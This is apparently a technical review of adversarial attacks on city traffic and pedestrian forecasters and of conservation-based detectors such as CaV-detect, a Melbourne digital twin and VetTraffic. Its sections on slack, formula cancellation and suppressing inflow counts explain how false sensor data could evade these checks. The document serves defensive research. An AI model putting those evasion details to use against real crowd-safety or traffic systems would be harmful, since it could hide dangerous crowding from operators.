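All three forecasters were vulnerable. PGD was the strongest attack overall. ST-ResNet was the easiest forecaster to manipulate, although it was generally the most accurate on clean data. Raising the limit on input changes usually made attacks more effective, but it made FGSM slightly less effective against the MLP, because a gradient calculated at the true input predicts the effect of small changes better than the effect of large ones.

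CaV-detect flagged every input that these three attacks produced, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%. The abstract of the journal version, which Ali and colleagues published in June 2024, also reports a 0% miss rate.

The history check alone caught every standard attack at every limit, so the combined miss rate would have been 0% even without the flow check. The flow check alone missed some attacks. It caught a larger share as the changes grew larger, and a smaller share when the inputs were aimed at the MLP than at the other models. The experiment is therefore good evidence for comparing inputs with earlier records, but much weaker evidence for flow conservation as a defence. An attacker who applies the same changes at every time step, as in the paper's adaptive attacks, always passes the history check and only has to evade the flow check.

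Ali and colleagues suggest that attacks on the MLP looked more valid because its simple design makes its gradients nearly linear, and any multiple of a valid input is also valid. The claim about multiples is correct, since doubling every count doubles both sides of each inequality. But the attacks add and subtract amounts according to the signs of the gradient instead of multiplying the input. The explanation would hold only if those changes happened to resemble a possible pattern of movement, which the paper doesn't test.

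The blind-attacker test also does not measure how much harm an attacker can do without triggering the alarm. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues later measured this for a conservation term on Melbourne's pedestrian counters.

### What the false-alarm figure means

CaV-detect's written rule has no adjustable threshold. It flags an input if either score is above zero, so the clean data should determine its false-alarm rate. Yet Ali and colleagues report results with the false-alarm rate "set to" at most 0.5%, which suggests that they chose a threshold to achieve it.

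The zero threshold may have flagged no more than 0.5% of clean inputs, or the threshold may have been raised until that was true. This matters to anyone reusing the check, because a higher threshold accepts small violations and lets more attacks through. A higher threshold would not affect the 0% headline as long as the history check's differences stayed above it, but it would affect the flow check's own miss rate.

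Whichever reading is right, the false alarms probably came from the flow check, since clean inputs from a fixed archive cannot fail the history check at a threshold of zero. They would also tend to come in groups, because the flow check examines all six half-hours in an input. One clean half-hour that breaks an inequality will trigger six alarms in a row as it moves through the window. A rate of 0.5% would then mean one such half-hour in about 1,200, or three hours of alarms every 25 days. An operator could avoid the repeats by running the flow check only on the newest half-hour and using the history check for the older ones.

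### How much a single cell can hide

The flow check's weaknesses follow from its inequalities. What follows is deduced from the published formulas, not measured in the paper's experiments.

The biggest weakness is slack, the distance between a true count and the limit. If every cell in a district has an inflow and an outflow of 100, the 24 neighbours of any cell send out 2,400 devices, so the cell's reported inflow can rise from 100 to 2,400 without failing the check. The limit is this loose because it is calculated as if every device leaving every neighbour could have gone to this one cell. Limits for the other cells are calculated the same way, so each departure can account for arrivals in 24 different cells.

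The check often has no effect in busy areas. The forecasters receive counts divided by 1,000 and capped at 1, so the largest count they can represent is 1,000. If a cell's neighbours send out an average of 42 devices each, their total outflow is more than 1,000, and no inflow within the normal range can exceed that total.

Slack can also explain why small attacks were harder to detect. Take a district where every count equals *u*, and an attacker who may change each count by up to ε. The attacker comes closest to breaking the inflow limit by raising one cell's inflow by ε and lowering all its neighbours' outflows by ε. The check then raises an alarm only if

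u + ε > 24(u − ε),

which simplifies to u < 1.09ε. With a limit of 10 devices, the check can only catch the attack where counts are below about 11. With a limit of 100, it can catch it where they are below about 109, which should cover much more of the city. Real districts are uneven, but the calculation suggests that most of the flow check's detections came from quiet areas.

A simple test for negative counts might have caught some of those attacks without a balance check. The paper's attack equations limit the size of each change but do not prevent negative counts, so subtracting 10 from an empty cell would produce −10 devices.

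The inequality also has no lower limit. If 900 people enter a square and the attacker reports 100, the square's inflow limit becomes easier to satisfy. This slightly tightens the outflow limits of the surrounding cells, because each counts the square among its 24 possible destinations, but in a busy district the other 23 easily make up the difference. The gap is serious in a crowd-safety system, since an attacker who wants to hide a dangerous build-up would lower the inflow. The city-wide total would show 800 missing arrivals, but CaV-detect does not check it.

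### When one error cancels another

CaV-detect combines the two excesses into one score for each cell. As printed in the 2023 preprint, the formula is

γ_v = max(0, inflow excess + outflow excess).

The formula adds the inflow and outflow excesses before replacing negative values with zero, so slack in one can cancel a violation in the other. The quiet cell in the table has an inflow excess of +30, which should trigger an alarm, and an outflow excess of −90, which is only slack. Their sum is −60, which the formula replaces with zero, so the cell passes even though it violates the preprint's own definition of a valid input.

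Writing out the sum shows how much information the score loses:

inflow excess + outflow excess = (inflow + outflow of the cell) − (inflow + outflow of the neighbours).

The score only indicates whether the cell has more total traffic than its 24 neighbours combined, so it no longer distinguishes arrivals from departures. An attacker could swap a cell's inflow of 900 and outflow of 100, making a cell that is filling up appear to be emptying, without changing any score on the grid.

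Replacing negative excesses with zero before adding them repairs the check. The quiet cell then scores 30 + 0 = 30 and correctly fails. The repaired check would still accept the swapped counts in most busy districts because of the slack, but it would enforce both inequalities and raise an alarm only when at least one is violated.

If the experiments used the score as printed, the cancellation may have caused some of the flow check's misses, and the corrected version would do better than the reported rates. If the software already treated the excesses separately, only the printed formula is wrong. Anyone building the check from the preprint or the journal version should remove the negative values before summing.

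### Cells that pass separately but not together

Even with that repair, the flow check can accept readings that no movement of devices could have produced. Suppose only six cells report any traffic, three in each of two distant parts of a city. In one part, cell C is within reach of A and B. In the other, D and E are within reach of F.

| Cell | Reported flow | Limit set by its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
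| A | 10 in | 10 |
| B | 10 in | 10 |
| C | 10 out | 20 |
| D | 10 out | 10 |
| E | 10 out | 10 |
| F | 10 in | 20 |

Every cell is within its limit, and the totals match, with 30 devices leaving and 30 arriving. But A and B each received ten devices that could only have come from C, which sent out only ten. On the other side of the city, D and E sent out 20 devices that could only have gone to F, which received ten.

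An attacker could produce these readings by reassigning recorded arrivals from one district to another. If the true inflows were 5 at A, 5 at B and 20 at F, the attacker has subtracted ten from F and added five each to A and B. The forecaster's input would show less traffic heading for F and more for the other district, although no device travelled between the two districts.

### Looking for a set of movements that fits

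A stronger test checks whether any set of movements between neighbouring cells could produce all the counts at once. This is a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation of how much can pass through a network from one end to the other.

The operator represents each cell by two points, a sender and a receiver, and links each sender to the receivers of its 24 neighbours with no capacity limit. An artificial starting point feeds each sender up to its cell's reported outflow, and each receiver can pass up to its cell's reported inflow to an artificial end point. A solver then finds the largest flow that can pass from start to end. If that flow equals both the total outflow and the total inflow, the amounts on the links are a set of movements that explains the readings. If it is smaller than either total, no such set exists.

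In the six-cell example, C can send a total of ten devices to A and B, and F can receive a total of ten from D and E. The maximum flow is 20, while total inflow and total outflow are each 30. The difference of 10 is a conservation residual, the number of reported movements that cannot be matched with a possible partner.

Gale (1957) proved in *A Theorem on Flows in Networks* exactly when a problem like this has a solution. In a network where every link has a capacity, all demands can be met if and only if no group of places has a total demand larger than the total capacity of the links leading into it. On the city grid, when total inflow equals total outflow, this means that the combined inflow of any group of cells must not exceed the combined outflow of all the cells that neighbour at least one of them. CaV-detect's inflow limit checks this only for single cells. A and B each pass, but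 their combined inflow is 20 devices, and the only cell that could have supplied them had an outflow of ten.

A grid of 1,024 cells has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible groups, too many to test one by one. Gale's proof shows why this is unnecessary. It adds an artificial start and end to the network and uses the minimum-cut theorem of Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson, which states that the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal separates the start from the end. After finding the largest flow, a solver can look for every point still reachable from the start by using spare capacity or redirecting flow already sent. The end cannot be among these points, or the flow could be increased. The full links at the edge of the reachable area are the bottleneck, and the solver can use them to identify a group that breaks the rule.

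Gale also showed that if all the counts are whole numbers and a solution exists, then a whole-number solution exists. Whole-number counts that pass the test can therefore be matched without splitting a taxi between cells.

An ordinary computer should be able to do the calculation for the Beijing grid well within a second, since the network has 2,050 points and about 25,000 links. The operator would need to run it once for each new half-hour.

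### Maximum flow on real mobility data

Chang, Koehler and colleagues (2024) used the same test for a different purpose in *Inferring Dynamic Networks from Marginals with Iterative Proportional Fitting*. They wanted to estimate how many people moved between each pair of places in an hour from only the total leaving each origin and the total reaching each destination. The usual method repeatedly scales the rows and columns of a table of past movements to match the new totals, but it sometimes fails to converge. One maximum-flow run shows in advance whether the method will converge, because it does so exactly when some table has the right totals and uses only the allowed links.

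When the test fails, their procedure finds what they call a blocking set, a group of origins with more departures than their possible destinations can accept in total. In the six-cell example, suppose the solver has sent ten devices from D to F, leaving E's ten with nowhere to go. The search starts at E, follows its only useful link to F, and then goes back to D, whose devices have filled F. D has no alternative destination either, so D and E form a blocking set, with 20 departures and room for ten. The operator then knows to check the counts for D, E and F, but not which of the three is false.

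Chang and colleagues ran the method on SafeGraph phone data for Richmond, Virginia, covering 1,098 neighbourhoods and 9,917 places such as shops. They allowed a link between a neighbourhood and a place only if the data showed at least one visit between January and October 2020, which left 8% of the possible pairs. The method failed for three of the 48 hours of data, all at night, although nobody had attacked the data. Chang and colleagues attribute such failures to noisy GPS signals, people without phones, and privacy rules that replace small counts with zero. They also prove that the method can fail in this setting only if entries are missing.

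A test that flags three clean hours out of 48 has a false-alarm rate of about 6%. The sample is small, and a geographical grid should produce fewer false alarms because its links come from the map and do not disappear when a rare journey goes unrecorded. Still, the result shows that ordinary gaps in the data can make an exact test fail. In one of the failed hours, adding two links made the totals fit. Chang and colleagues add links automatically, which is sensible for estimating movements, but a security check that did this would add a nonexistent route to make an attacker's false counts fit. It would be safer to leave the links unchanged and raise an alarm only when the unmatched flow exceeds a limit learned from clean data.

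The grid test requires the same conditions as the test on the city-wide total, and position fixes must also be frequent enough that no taxi moves beyond the 5 by 5 block between them. If the operator adds sources and sinks to the edge cells to account for taxis crossing the boundary, an attacker could use that extra capacity to make false traffic there pass the test.

Where those conditions hold, a blind attacker would rarely pass. If the attack changes each of the 2,048 counts in a half-hour by 10 devices, in roughly random directions, total inflow and total outflow will typically differ by about 10 × √2,048, or 450 devices. An informed attacker can make the totals match and shift arrivals only between cells that share a possible origin. The maximum-flow test accepts such inputs because the false movements could have happened.

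### Why the stronger test needs the original counts

Capping counts at 1,000 does not make clean data fail the flow check. Suppose a cell's true inflow is no larger than its neighbours' combined outflow. If no neighbour's outflow exceeds 1,000, capping leaves the outflows unchanged and can only reduce the inflow, so the inequality still holds. If at least one neighbour's outflow exceeds 1,000, the capped outflows total at least 1,000, and the capped inflow cannot be larger than that. However, capping can hide a violation. An inflow of 2,500 against a combined outflow of 1,200 is impossible, but after capping, the check compares 1,000 with 1,200 and the data passes.

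The maximum-flow test is different because it compares exact totals across groups of cells. Suppose C sends 2,000 devices, half to A and half to B. After capping, A and B report 1,000 arrivals each, but C reports only 1,000 departures. Half of the arrivals have no matching departures, so genuine data fail in the same way as the false data in the six-cell example.

The operator therefore has to run the test on the original counts, before the software scales and caps them. The test then misses any changes an attacker makes afterwards. To detect these, the operator can scale and cap the checked counts again just before the forecast and confirm that the result matches the forecaster's input.

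## Checking sparse pedestrian counters against the street network

The Beijing grid records arrivals and departures for every cell, so a check can compare its counts directly. Pedestrian counters cover too little of a city for that. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues mapped Melbourne's walkable streets as 4,013 junctions joined by 9,842 directed segments, with a separate segment for each walking direction. Their 58 counters cover 116 of those segments. Their check, published in September 2026, estimates the flow on every segment, measures how far the estimates are from balancing, and combines that with the ordinary prediction error into one alarm score.

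### Why a direct balance fails

Balancing flows at a junction requires a counter on every arm. Melbourne's 58 streets with counters meet at most 116 junctions, so at least 97% of the city's junctions have no counter on any arm.

The operator could try to use the balance to fill in the missing flows. In *Graph-based Semi-Supervised & Active Learning for Edge Flows*, Jia, Schaub and colleagues (2019) keep the measured flows fixed and choose the others to minimize the sum of squared imbalances, with a small penalty on large flows so that there is only one answer. They proved that if nothing enters or leaves the network, this can recover every flow exactly from *m* − *n* + 1 well-chosen measurements, where *m* is the number of segments and *n* the number of junctions. For Melbourne, the formula gives 9,842 − 4,013 + 1 = 5,830 segments, about 50 times as many as have counters.

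With so few measurements, a huge number of walking patterns fit the same data. If 50 people walk round the left side of a block with no counters instead of the right, every junction still balances and no counter's reading changes. *FlowSymm* (Demirci, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the number of independent rearrangements of this kind. For Melbourne, the number is at least 5,714, even if the counters measured each direction separately and the operator knew every source and sink.

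The counters used in the study don't separate the directions, which makes the problem worse. A junction's balance depends on how many more people walk towards it than away from it, and a two-way total doesn't show this. Any 58 counts can therefore be made to balance. If half the people on each metered street walked each way, and nobody walked anywhere else, every junction would balance exactly without any sources or sinks. This is unrealistic, because everyone would have to turn round at the end of the street, but conservation alone cannot rule it out, or any other reading. A check also needs some knowledge of how people normally move through the streets, which the Melbourne model has to learn from past data.

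The City of Melbourne publishes directional counts. Its *Pedestrian Counting System Monthly Counts per Hour* now has a column for each direction, and its *Pedestrian Counting System* (2023) gives directional counts for each minute of the past hour. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues have been collecting the minute-level data for later work. Directional counts would rule out the half-each-way split as an explanation for false readings, although unmetered side streets could still cause many of them.

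### Estimating the flow on every segment

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues call their model a digital twin, meaning a model that uses each new reading to correct its estimate of conditions on the real streets. The twin stores the current state of each street segment as a list of numbers. A graph neural network updates these numbers each hour from the states of connected segments, the weather, the time, and whether there is a holiday or large event. The twin then converts each segment's state into an estimated number of walkers. Adding the estimates for the two directions of a metered street gives the count its sensor should report.

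When the readings arrive, the twin subtracts its predictions from them. If it predicted 510 people on a street and the counter counts 560, the difference is +50. The twin uses this difference to adjust its estimates for that street and for segments up to four steps away, with a learned weight for each distance that sets the strength of the correction. This reduced the average prediction error from 58.4 to 54.1 people an hour. The best existing forecaster in the comparison had an error of 58.9.

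The correction also lets an attacker use a false count to change the estimates for the counter's own street and the streets around it. If the attacker keeps reporting similar false counts, the twin's predictions may move closer to them, which shrinks the prediction error.

To test the estimates for unmetered streets, the researchers withheld ten counters and estimated their counts from the other 48. The average error was 71.3 people an hour, compared with 92.6 for kriging, a standard method that takes a weighted average of nearby measurements. The improvement was 23% overall, but it fell to 6% at three steps from a working counter and disappeared beyond four.

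Estimates of vehicle traffic in Paris also get worse away from the counters. *Reconstructing hourly traffic on every street of a capital* (Jurado, Wemmert and Reiminger, 2026) used counters on 4.9% of road segments. Its model explained 89% of the variation at a withheld counter when the district had other counters, but 74% when it had none. On the few local streets with counters, the typical error was about half the flow. *Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Network for Urban Spaces* (2025) reports good results with coverage as low as 1%, but Jurado and colleagues point out that those tests placed the sensors at random, while real counters are mostly on main roads.

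According to the City of Melbourne's *Pedestrian Counting System*, the city also chose its counter sites deliberately, based on retail and event activity, regular pedestrian use, and the flows into and out of those areas. The ten withheld counters were therefore probably on fairly busy streets, and the estimates for quiet lanes could be much worse.

An estimate that relied less on the counters would be useful for checking their counts. Sevtsuk, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *We shape our buildings, but do they then shape us?*, modelled foot traffic throughout central Melbourne from the locations of homes, jobs, stations and other destinations. They used 32 counters to calibrate the model, but an attacker who falsified today's counts could not change its estimate of a normal weekday. The model covers only three peak hours on working days, so it could not replace an hourly check.

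### Measuring the imbalance

At each junction, the conservation residual is

r = people arriving − people leaving − net number absorbed there.

The net number absorbed at a junction is the number of people who enter its sinks minus the number who emerge from its sources. If the twin estimates that 500 people an hour arrive from the junction's three streets, 460 leave along them and 30 enter a station, the residual is 500 − 460 − 30 = 10 people an hour.

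A small neural network estimates the number absorbed, using the number of building entrances, the presence of a transit stop, the capacity of any car parks and conditions such as the hour and the weather. The formula then keeps the estimate between −L and +L, where L is a limit the model learns for each junction, and training penalises large values of L.

Without a limit, the model could account for almost any imbalance. Suppose that during training it estimates that 500 people an hour arrive at an ordinary street corner and 200 leave. It could attribute the difference of 300 to people going indoors, which would make the residual zero, and training would not correct the flow estimates. With a limit of 40, the residual is at least 260, so training pushes the estimates closer to agreement.

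The absorption formula does not use the pedestrian counts, so a false reading cannot directly create a new sink that would account for it. But the absorption term has to cover much more than stations. The researchers assigned people using shop doors in the middle of a street to the nearer junction, and included in the same term anyone still on the street when the hour ended. The term presumably also has to include people who walk off the edge of the map. Because it covers so much, the twin can more easily attribute a real imbalance to ordinary absorption.

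### Combining the two kinds of evidence

The detector calculates one score for the whole city each hour:

z = (y − ŷ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (y − ŷ) + λ(r₁² + r₂² + … + r₄₀₁₃²).

Here y is the list of 58 counts received, and ŷ is the list of counts the twin predicted. V is a table of how large each counter's prediction errors usually are and how the errors of different counters vary together, measured on data assumed to be free of attacks. If the counters' errors were unrelated, the part before the plus sign would be the sum of (error / typical error)². A reading 60 people above its prediction would add 4 to the score at a counter with a typical error of 30, but only 0.25 at one with a typical error of 120. Because V also includes how errors vary together, two counters that usually exceed their predictions together add less to the score when both do so, and more when one is above its prediction and the other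 is below.

The rest of the formula is the conservation term, which is the sum of the squared residuals at the 4,013 junctions, multiplied by the conservation weight λ. With λ = 0, the detector uses only prediction errors. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues chose λ = 10 and used the same weight in training, where it penalises flow estimates that don't balance. The value is specific to this model because prediction errors and imbalances are on different scales. Anyone applying the model to another city would have to tune λ again.

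The total score does not show where a problem is, but an operator could look at the residuals for individual junctions. Many of these contain no new information, because a correction reaches only four steps from a counter and the latest readings do not affect estimates at junctions beyond that. The residuals at those junctions still add to the score and raise the alarm threshold. Using only the junctions near counters might make the check more sensitive.

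Squaring the raw residuals also gives busy junctions more influence. An imbalance of 100 people at a junction used by 2,000 is a 5% error and adds 10,000 before weighting, while an imbalance of 20 at a junction used by 40 is a 50% error and adds 400. *Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection* (Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier detector from the same university, for attacks on water networks, that dealt with this by dividing each imbalance by the inflow. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.979. The score fell to 0.930 without the conservation features and to 0.917 when the features were present but not normalised. Pedestrian counts differ from water flows, but dividing by the inflow would be easy to test.

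The half-each-way argument matters for the conservation term because the residual depends on how the twin splits a count by direction. Suppose the true count on one of the three streets at the station junction is 510, and an attacker reports 810. If the twin splits the extra 300 people evenly, 150 more arrive at the junction by that street and 150 more leave by it, so the residual stays at 10. If it treats all 300 as arrivals, the residual rises to 310 unless other streets carry them away.

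The published correction formula applies the same difference to both directions of a metered street, so much of any imbalance after a false reading must come from how the twin adjusts the neighbouring streets and from its predictions in later hours. The conservation law is independent of the model's learned parameters, as Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues say, but the residual comes from learned estimates, so a differently trained twin could respond differently to the same false count. The street layout seems to matter, since most of the protection disappeared when they replaced it with a graph based only on distance.

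### Four attacks on five counters

The researchers trained the twin on data from January 2019 to June 2022, leaving out the pandemic period from March 2020 to October 2021. They used the second half of 2022 to set the alarm threshold and tested on 2023 and 2024. In the main detection tests, the attacker controlled five of the 58 counters, chosen because their streets lie on many of the shortest routes through the network. The researchers repeated each attack from at least 200 randomly chosen start times and allowed each detector a week to flag it. For a fair comparison, they tuned every detector to the same false-alarm rate, 1.1% of clean hours.

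Replay and scaling are the simplest attacks. In a replay attack, each compromised counter repeats its own readings from a day or a week earlier. In the scaling attack reported here, each compromised counter multiplies the true count by 0.8, so 150 people become 120. In a coordinated attack, the attacker invents a pattern of walking and reports the counts that pattern would produce at all five counters. In the optimised attack, the attacker knows the detector's weights and threshold, and uses gradients to distort the estimated flows as much as possible while trying not to trigger the alarm.

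The table gives the median hours from the start of an attack to the first alarm. CATCH, published in 2025, was the strongest existing detector in the comparison.

| Attack | CATCH | Twin without conservation (λ = 0) | Twin with conservation (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 17 | 18 | 15 |
| Scaling by 0.8 | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Coordinated | 93 | 95 | 31 |
| Optimised | not detected | not detected | 64 |

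"Not detected" means that the detector raised no alarm during the week in the median run.

Conservation makes little difference to detecting replay and scaling attacks, because these attacks already produce large prediction errors. The share of replay attacks that went unnoticed for the whole week fell from 5% to 3%, and the share of scaling attacks from 3% to 2%. The gains over CATCH are smaller than the variation between training runs. But in comparisons on the same attacks, the twin with conservation raised the alarm before CATCH in 71% of cases.

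The coordinated attack gives much better evidence that the conservation term helps. Without the term, the twin took 95 hours and was no better than CATCH, so the more elaborate network alone does not explain the improvement to 31 hours. A weight of λ = 1 gave 58 hours. VUS-PR, a threshold-free measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.39 to 0.66.

It is less clear how typical these coordinated attacks are. Under the study's definition, the attacker may invent any pattern of flows. Since each counter is on a different street, some pattern fits every possible set of false counts, including careless ones. The 31-hour figure therefore depends on the patterns the researchers chose, and an attacker who invented them differently might do better or worse.

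Even 31 hours is too long for some uses. The City of Melbourne lists emergency response and assessing crowds at major events among the uses of its counts. An attack that started on the afternoon of a festival would typically go unnoticed until the following night. Analysts preparing monthly retail figures or planning decisions would have plenty of time to remove the false data.

### How soon an alarm would come by chance

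The study measures delay up to the first alarm after the attack begins, whatever caused it. At a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, a detector raises nearly two false alarms a week on average. If those alarms fell independently in each hour, half of all attacks would be "detected" within 63 hours by a detector that ignored them completely:

0.989⁶³ ≈ 0.5.

This is almost the same as the 64 hours for the optimised attack, so the alarms in those 64 hours are weak evidence that the detector was responding to the attack itself. An attack that always kept the score below the threshold would never trigger an alarm. Some of the alarms may have come in hours when the clean data alone would have pushed the score over the threshold, and others in hours when the attacker's calculations failed.

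False alarms probably come in clusters, which makes the typical wait for one longer. If they were independent, only 16% of weeks would pass without one, but CUSUM, a classical detector that adds up small deviations over time, raised no alarm for a week in 48% of the tests with a slowly growing bias. The optimised attack may also suppress alarms. Both effects could explain why the twin without conservation usually raised no alarm all week.

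The conservation term improved detection of the optimised attack on the threshold-free measure, from 0.21 to 0.48. That supports a real effect, but the 64 hours should not be taken as the time needed to recognise an expert attacker. The researchers could settle this by starting the clock at the same random times without an attack and reporting how long the first alarm takes. The result for the coordinated attack is more reliable, because 31 hours is about half the wait expected from independent false alarms, and clustering of false alarms would make that expected wait even longer.

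Point adjustment, another common way of scoring detectors, hides the problem entirely. It credits a detector with every hour of an attack if it flags any one of them, so a false alarm that happens to fall during an attack can count as detecting all of it. On the optimised attack, CUSUM's F1 score rose from 0.11 under a stricter rule to 0.91 with point adjustment, and the conservation detector's rose from 0.57 to 0.96. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues included the adjusted scores only to show how misleading they are.

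### Silent counters

The check also needs a rule for missing readings. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues treated gaps of up to six hours as zero pedestrians, reasoning that a sensor sends no record when nobody passes. They classed longer gaps as outages and excluded them from training and testing.

The first assumption fits the minute-level data but may not fit the hourly archive. The City of Melbourne says the archive records an hour without pedestrians as zero. If so, a missing hour is more likely to be a fault, and filling it with a zero adds a false reading to data the model treats as clean. That would make the clean scores more variable and the alarm less sensitive. The effect may be small, since only 4.1% of the data was missing or affected by outages.

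The rule for longer gaps matters more for security. An attacker who cannot fake convincing counts may still be able to disconnect a counter. A live system that followed the study's rule would drop that counter from the check after six hours, so the operator would need a separate alarm for counters that stop reporting.

### The cost, and which parts do the work

Adding the conservation term raised the average prediction error by 1.5%, from 54.1 to 54.9 people an hour. Error rose more, by 4.5%, from 39.8 to 41.6, on a measure that scores the model's whole predicted distribution of counts. A much larger weight, λ = 1,000, made the predictions much worse, raising this second error to 63.5, because the model balanced its estimated flows by fitting the counts less closely.

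Detecting coordinated attacks three times faster seems worth the extra accuracy lost at λ = 10. Computing time is also manageable. Training took 3.8 hours on one consumer graphics card, and processing each new hour of data takes about 21 milliseconds.

The researchers removed parts of the system to see where the protection came from. They measured the attack margin, which is the fraction by which the conservation term reduces the worst damage found for an attacker who stays below the alarm threshold. With five compromised counters, the margin was 0.39 for the full system, 0.15 when conservation was used only in training, and 0.21 when it was used only in the alarm score.

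There are good reasons to use conservation in both training and the score. If it is used only in training, the model learns flows that nearly balance, but the detector never checks whether they still do. A detector that uses it only in the score examines residuals that the model never learned to keep small, and their normal variation hides the effect of an attack. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that neither use is enough alone and that their effects do not simply add up. But 0.15 and 0.21 add up to 0.36, which is close to 0.39, so each seems to provide roughly half the benefit.

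Removing the limit on sources and sinks had a more serious effect. They absorbed the model's imbalances, so the residual became small and the conservation term stopped being useful. An operator who adapts the method to another city should therefore check the learned limits against what is at each junction. A limit of several hundred people an hour is plausible beside a railway station, but at a corner with two small shops it probably means that the model is using a nonexistent sink to offset its own errors.

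## Checking speeds and vehicle reports, which have no exact balance

Flow conservation gives no exact equation for speeds or for one car's report of its own position, so checks on these data look for agreement with other measurements. Some compare each sensor's readings with those of its neighbours, because conditions usually change gradually along a road. Others use a source that the attacker does not control, for example by comparing phone reports with roadside camera data. Genuine data can fail either comparison, so a disagreement suggests a false reading but does not prove one.

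### Comparing a sensor with its neighbours

Zhang's detector, VetTraffic, first computes neighbour residuals, the differences between a sensor's reading and the weighted averages of the readings upstream and downstream. It uses the links in the forecaster's road graph to calculate these averages. If a sensor reports 45 mph while the upstream average is 64 mph and the downstream average is 60 mph, its residuals are −19 and −15 mph.

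Another term measures abrupt change over time. It equals the latest of three consecutive readings, minus twice the middle one, plus the first. A steady slowdown of 60, 55 and 50 mph gives zero, while a sudden drop of 60, 60 and 45 mph gives −15.

These checks do not test conservation. At the back of a real queue, one sensor may read 25 mph while the next one upstream reads 65, which gives a residual of −40 although both sensors are correct. The same formula can also go wrong on vehicle counts. Where flows of 800 and 700 vehicles an hour merge into 1,500, the neighbour residual is the downstream count minus the average of the two upstream counts, which gives a surplus of 750 although the flows balance.

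A fixed limit on these residuals would therefore flag a lot of ordinary traffic. VetTraffic instead interprets the residuals with a neural network, which passes information along the road links in both directions and gives every sensor a suspicion score between 0 and 1. At each training step, Zhang attacked a set of sensors, labelled the ones whose readings had changed, and trained the network to score those high and all others low. The score is a learned estimate of plausibility, and Zhang acknowledges that a genuine event resembling the training attacks could also raise it.

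### Passing the suspicion to the forecaster

CaV-detect accepts or flags a whole input. VetTraffic keeps the input and tells the forecaster which parts of it look doubtful:

adjusted input = readings + adapter(readings, suspicion scores, neighbour averages, residuals).

At the start of training, the adapter, a small network, outputs only zeros, so the forecaster behaves exactly as it did without the adapter. Zhang decided against replacing suspicious readings with the neighbours' average, because that throws away the sensor's own information and fails when the attacker has altered the neighbours too.

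The forecaster's weights stay fixed while the detector and adapter learn. The forecaster has already had adversarial training on the attack that VetTraffic is meant to stop. During training, Zhang kept whichever version had the lowest error under attack on separate validation data, or the original forecaster if no adapter helped.

### False readings shaped like congestion

Zhang's attack does not limit the size of each change. The attacker chooses a false traffic jam as the desired forecast and searches for readings that push the forecaster towards it. The search penalises readings that disagree with their neighbours, change abruptly or differ from the true values at many sensors. The search tends to produce a smooth slowdown along the target corridor, with smaller changes at adjacent sensors to make it look natural.

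These penalties reduce the quantities the detector measures but cannot eliminate them. An attacker who controls a limited stretch of road must bring the false speeds back up to the true ones near its edge. The further the false speeds are from the true ones, the steeper that rise must be.

Standard adversarial training, which uses changes of limited size, left a larger error than no defence in five of the 15 combinations of forecaster and data set. The table therefore compares VetTraffic with a stronger baseline, adversarial training on the congestion-shaped attack itself. Errors are averages over the five target sensors, in mph for METR-LA and PEMS-BAY and in vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4. In the wider attack, the attacker also alters sensors two links away from the corridor, which never happened in training.

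| Forecaster, data set | No defence | Adversarial training | VetTraffic | Wider attack, adversarial training | Wider attack, VetTraffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 41.1 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 13.2 |
| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | 30.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 | 29.5 | 27.2 |
| Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 | 61.5 | 36.5 | 32.2 | 37.8 | 33.1 |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | 47.3 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 25.6 | 22.3 |
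| STGCN, METR-LA | 29.7 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| STGCN, PeMS-D4 | 64.8 | 26.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 | 21.7 |
| DCRNN, PEMS-BAY | 56.5 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 31.4 | 26.3 |
| DCRNN, METR-LA | 41.2 | 25.9 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 23.2 |
| DCRNN, PeMS-D4 | 102.5 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 42.0 | 35.8 |
| STTN, PEMS-BAY | 40.2 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 21.0 | 15.6 |
| STTN, METR-LA | 29.3 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| STTN, PeMS-D4 | 36.9 | 17.5 | 17.2 | 21.1 | 20.4 |
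| STAGGCN, PEMS-BAY | 76.4 | 34.2 | 27.1 | 40.4 | 33.2 |
| STAGGCN, METR-LA | 105.0 | 59.3 | 50.0 | 61.5 | 52.3 |
| STAGGCN, PeMS-D4 | 137.2 | 32.8 | 32.4 | 34.4 | 34.1 |

VetTraffic has the lower error in 13 of the 15 pairs. Both exceptions are on METR-LA, which Zhang describes as the noisiest of the three networks. The two methods tie with STGCN, because no adapter helped on the validation data, and VetTraffic is 0.9 mph worse with STTN. Two of the 13 wins, for STTN and STAGGCN on PeMS-D4, are by less than half a vehicle. Zhang measured the variation between training runs for only three pairs, so these two wins may be ties.

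Most of the protection comes from adversarial training on the right attack. In the median pair of forecaster and dataset, this training reduces the error by 55%, and VetTraffic removes 12% of what is left. The remaining errors are still 2.6 to 13 times those of the undefended forecasters on clean data. Graph WaveNet's error of 26.6 mph on METR-LA makes its forecasts useless for routing, with or without the detector. In one pair, STTN on PeMS-D4, standard adversarial training did better than both, with an error of 13.6.

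### Wider attacks and a plainer detector

Zhang argues that detection generalises where adversarial training does not, because the detector learns what false data look like instead of how to correct for one attack. VetTraffic keeps its lead on the wider attack, again in 13 of 15 pairs. For three pairs, Zhang also widened the attack to sensors three links away. VetTraffic's lead grew from 2.7 to 3.5 mph for Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY and from 4.7 to 6.2 vehicles on PeMS-D4. For STGCN on PEMS-BAY, it rose from 1.1 to 3.3 mph at two links, then fell to 2.0 mph at three.

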